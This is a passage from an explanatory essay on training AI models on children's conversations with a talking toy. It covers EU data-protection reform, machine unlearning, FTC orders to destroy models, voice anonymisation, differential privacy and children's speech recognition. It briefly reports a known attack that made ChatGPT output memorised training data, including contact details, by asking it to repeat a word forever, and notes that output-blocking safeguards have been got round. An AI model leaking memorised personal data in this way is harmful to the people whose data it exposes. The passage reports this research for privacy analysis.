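Critics and more neutral observers disagree about how much this would change. The privacy group noyb (2026) argues that AI companies' interests would generally prevail over users' rights. But according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the balancing test remains because the new article refers to Article 6(1)(f). ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* made the same point about the Commission's version, arguing that it created no presumption in favour of AI. The text would mostly help companies with the first step of the test, which the bear's maker would pass anyway. noyb's concern is more plausible as a prediction than as a reading of the text, since courts and regulators may give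 more weight to an interest that legislators have named.

In *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), the teachers' unions in ETUCE also objected that a leaked draft had removed the Commission's "exclusion for children". The wording that SealMetrics quotes only told companies to take particular care with children in the balancing test, and did not exclude them. Article 6(1)(f) already contains the same instruction, as the unions acknowledge, so removing the repetition would change little in law.

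The right to object could matter more to families. The Council relies on the existing right in Article 21 of the GDPR, under which a company may refuse an objection if it has compelling reasons to continue. The Commission's unconditional right would have let the mother stop the training whatever the company's reasons.

The Council's rules could help the bear's maker because they would allow sensitive data, such as health data, to remain in training material if it was there only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. But a toy maker would struggle to call the data incidental if it knew that children regularly confide in its bear.

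Under another proposal, pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, would not count as personal data for a third party that could not identify the people concerned. The GDPR would still apply to any processor. The bear's maker might then replace the girl's name with a code and pass her conversations to an independent model developer, which could claim that the GDPR did not apply to it. That claim would fail if the conversations themselves identified her.

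The consent rule for devices would stay in the ePrivacy Directive, with clearer exceptions. Cornelißen lists exceptions for communication, requested services, audience measurement, security and some advertising measurement, but none for training AI. So even if the package passed in the Council's form, the bear's maker might still need the mother's consent.

None of this was law in early December 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament planned to settle its own position in February. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that its camps still disagreed widely in October. An adviser to one of its members expected talks to run past February, according to *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (Duball, 2026). Parliament, the Council and the Commission must then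 agree on a common text. The changes would not apply in the UK.

### Removing a conversation from a trained model

A company can erase a child's conversations from its logs by finding the records and deleting them, but a model trained on those conversations has no such records. One sentence from the child may have changed millions of the model's weights by tiny amounts, and other children's sentences changed the same weights.

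Models sometimes memorise passages from their training data and repeat them word for word. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it stopped and produced text from its training data, including real people's contact details. Earlier work by Carlini and colleagues found that larger models memorise more, and that models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in their training data.

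The model is therefore unlikely to repeat word for word a sentence that the girl spoke only once. But children repeat themselves, and if she starts every conversation with her full name, a year of logs could contain it hundreds of times, next to her school and her brother's name. A company can reduce the risk by removing duplicates and identifying details before training, and by blocking answers that match its training data. But blocking leaves the information in the model, and King and colleagues note that people have repeatedly got around such safeguards.

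The surest way to remove a child's data from a model is to delete her conversations from the training set and retrain the model from scratch. Retraining a small speech recogniser might take a day, but retraining a large language model could cost many millions of dollars, so no company will do it for each deletion request.

Machine unlearning methods aim to remove the influence of particular data from a model with less computation than full retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed one in 2021 that divides the training data into separate groups and trains a small model on each. If the data are in 100 groups and one family asks for deletion, the company retrains only the model trained on that family's data. This guarantees that the deleted data no longer influence the models, but each model is trained on just 1% of the examples, so the method is poorly suited to large language models.

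Other methods adjust a finished model so that it no longer produces the unwanted information. They are faster, but it is hard to tell whether the model has lost the information or only stopped producing it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this by compressing models to four bits per weight after unlearning. With unlearning methods designed to keep the model useful, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose before compression and 83% after it. This is a concern for toy makers, who would use compression to fit a language model into a toy.

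A more practical answer is to replace the model regularly. The company could remove deleted conversations from its training set at once and, every six months, replace the model with a new version trained from a base model that was never trained on customers' data. A deleted conversation could then influence the bear for at most six months, and the company could state that period in its retention policy. This works only while the company controls every copy of the model, and it can't recall a model whose weights it has published.

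The law on this is unsettled. COPPA lets a parent have a child's personal information deleted, but the rule does not mention models. Whether a model trained on that information must also be deleted may depend on whether it still contains the information in a usable form. That test would suggest deleting a model that can reproduce a child's address, but not one that only became slightly better at conversation.

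Under EDPB Opinion 28/2024, a model is anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. Regulators must judge this case by case, and the company must document its evidence that the model is anonymous. If the model is not anonymous, a child's right to erasure could apply to it.

### When a regulator orders a model destroyed

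The FTC has sometimes required companies that obtained training data unlawfully to destroy the model as well as the data. King and colleagues count three such cases, against the photo storage company Everalbum, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid and the company formerly called Weight Watchers. Everalbum had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition, and its 2021 settlement required it to delete the models and algorithms it had built with them.

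In 2022, the FTC alleged that Weight Watchers had collected children's data without proper parental consent and kept it indefinitely. The data came from Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The company paid $1.5 million, deleted the data and had to destroy any algorithms derived from it. The maker of a talking bear could face the same remedy if it trained a model on children's conversations without parental consent.

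Destroying a model removes the profit from breaking the law, which a modest fine may not do. But the FTC has not used the remedy consistently: a year after Kurbo, its Alexa settlement let Amazon keep the products it had already made. King and colleagues found no FTC action against a large language model developer for privacy violations by 2025. An order to destroy a model that hundreds of millions of people use would be far more disruptive than the Kurbo order, and a court might find it disproportionate if children's conversations were a tiny part of the training data.

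The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) accepts that regulators may order a company to erase unlawfully processed data, or to erase the model itself if lesser measures would not work. If a company trains a model unlawfully but the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR would not apply to its later use, though a regulator could still penalise the training. A toy maker that buys a model should check how the developer obtained the training data.

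### Can a company make a child's speech anonymous?

Names are easier to remove from a transcript than other identifying details, but a filter can still miss them if speech recognition spells an unusual name as an ordinary word. Even with the names removed, the remaining details may together identify a child. King and colleagues consider it debatable whether anyone can fully anonymise chat data.

The company also has to disguise the voice in a recording. A common method separates what someone said from how they sound, then rebuilds the speech in an artificial voice. Researchers test the result by checking whether speaker-recognition software can match the altered recording to other recordings of the same person. They should assume that the attacker knows which method the company used and has trained the software on similarly altered voices, because a method that fools only an unprepared attacker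 gives little protection.

Developers built most voice anonymization systems for adults. *Children's Voice Privacy* (Kulkarni, Teixeira and colleagues, 2025) tested six of them on three collections of children's speech. The systems still hid the children's identities, but they damaged the speech much more than they damage adults' speech. This weakens the case for keeping the anonymized recordings, because a company wants children's speech for training precisely for its high pitch, uneven rhythm and still-developing pronunciation. A system that smooths out these features protects the child but makes the data less useful to the company.

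A company can also limit what any one child contributes to a model, using a technique called differential privacy. During training it caps each child's influence and adds random noise. The guarantee compares two data sets, D and D′, that differ only in whether one child's conversations are included. For every set S of possible trained models:

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

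Here δ is a very small allowance for failure. With ε = 1, including the girl's data can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ. With ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, which is very weak protection. The company must also apply the guarantee to each child rather than to each sentence, or a girl who repeats her name every day will have much weaker protection than the published figure. More noise makes the model less accurate, especially for unusual speakers, who may include the children for whom speech recognisers already make the most errors.

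### Do speech recognisers need children's recordings?

The best argument for training on children's speech is that recognisers make more mistakes with it.

Researchers measure the accuracy of speech recognition by the word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. *Kid-Whisper* (Attia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's Whisper recogniser on American pupils aged about 8 to 11. Cleaning a set of children's recordings and training on them reduced the error rate of a small version from 13.9% to 9.1%, and of a medium version from 13.2% to 8.6%. The same models have an error rate of about 3% on adults reading audiobooks, though part of that gap comes from the difference between reading aloud and talking freely rather than from age. Newer recognisers probably do better, but the experiment shows that training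 on children's recordings can remove about a third of the errors.

Those errors affect privacy as well as convenience, because a mistranscribed word can end up in a child's profile or set off a safety alert to her parents. Better recognition would also make it more practical to transcribe speech on the toy itself.

The argument justifies using children's recordings to train a speech recogniser, which needs short clips and accurate transcripts, but not training a language model on a year of a child's private conversations. The language model receives text, so it learns nothing from her pronunciation. The recordings for the speech recogniser also don't have to come from the company's own customers.

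Kid-Whisper's data came from research. The My Science Tutor collection, which companies can license, contains roughly 400 hours of speech from about 1,300 pupils who discussed science with a computer tutor. Their conversations resemble the questions the girl asks her bear. But the pupils were in the third to fifth grades, so the collection is of little use for a toy for four-year-olds, whose speech is harder to recognise. A toy maker could fill that gap by paying families for recording sessions with a clear beginning and end, as in the studies of early language that Li and colleagues describe. It would have to recruit children with different accents and speech disabilities, or errors in recognising their speech would remain.

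Synthetic speech is cheaper than recordings of real children. Software can read thousands of invented sentences in childlike voices, and the company already has the correct transcript of each. But a generator trained mainly on adults may raise the pitch without reproducing the way a four-year-old hesitates or says "wabbit". Training the generator on real children's speech to fix this would require recordings, though perhaps from a few hundred volunteers instead of every customer.

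A toy maker can train a language model on conversations that adults write in the style of children, or that another model generates and experts correct. Testers posing as children can find dangerous answers before the toy goes on sale. These methods won't cover everything real children ask, so the maker could also add a button to its app that lets parents donate a single conversation after reading it. Few parents may use it, and those who do may not be typical, but the company would know that each of them had agreed.
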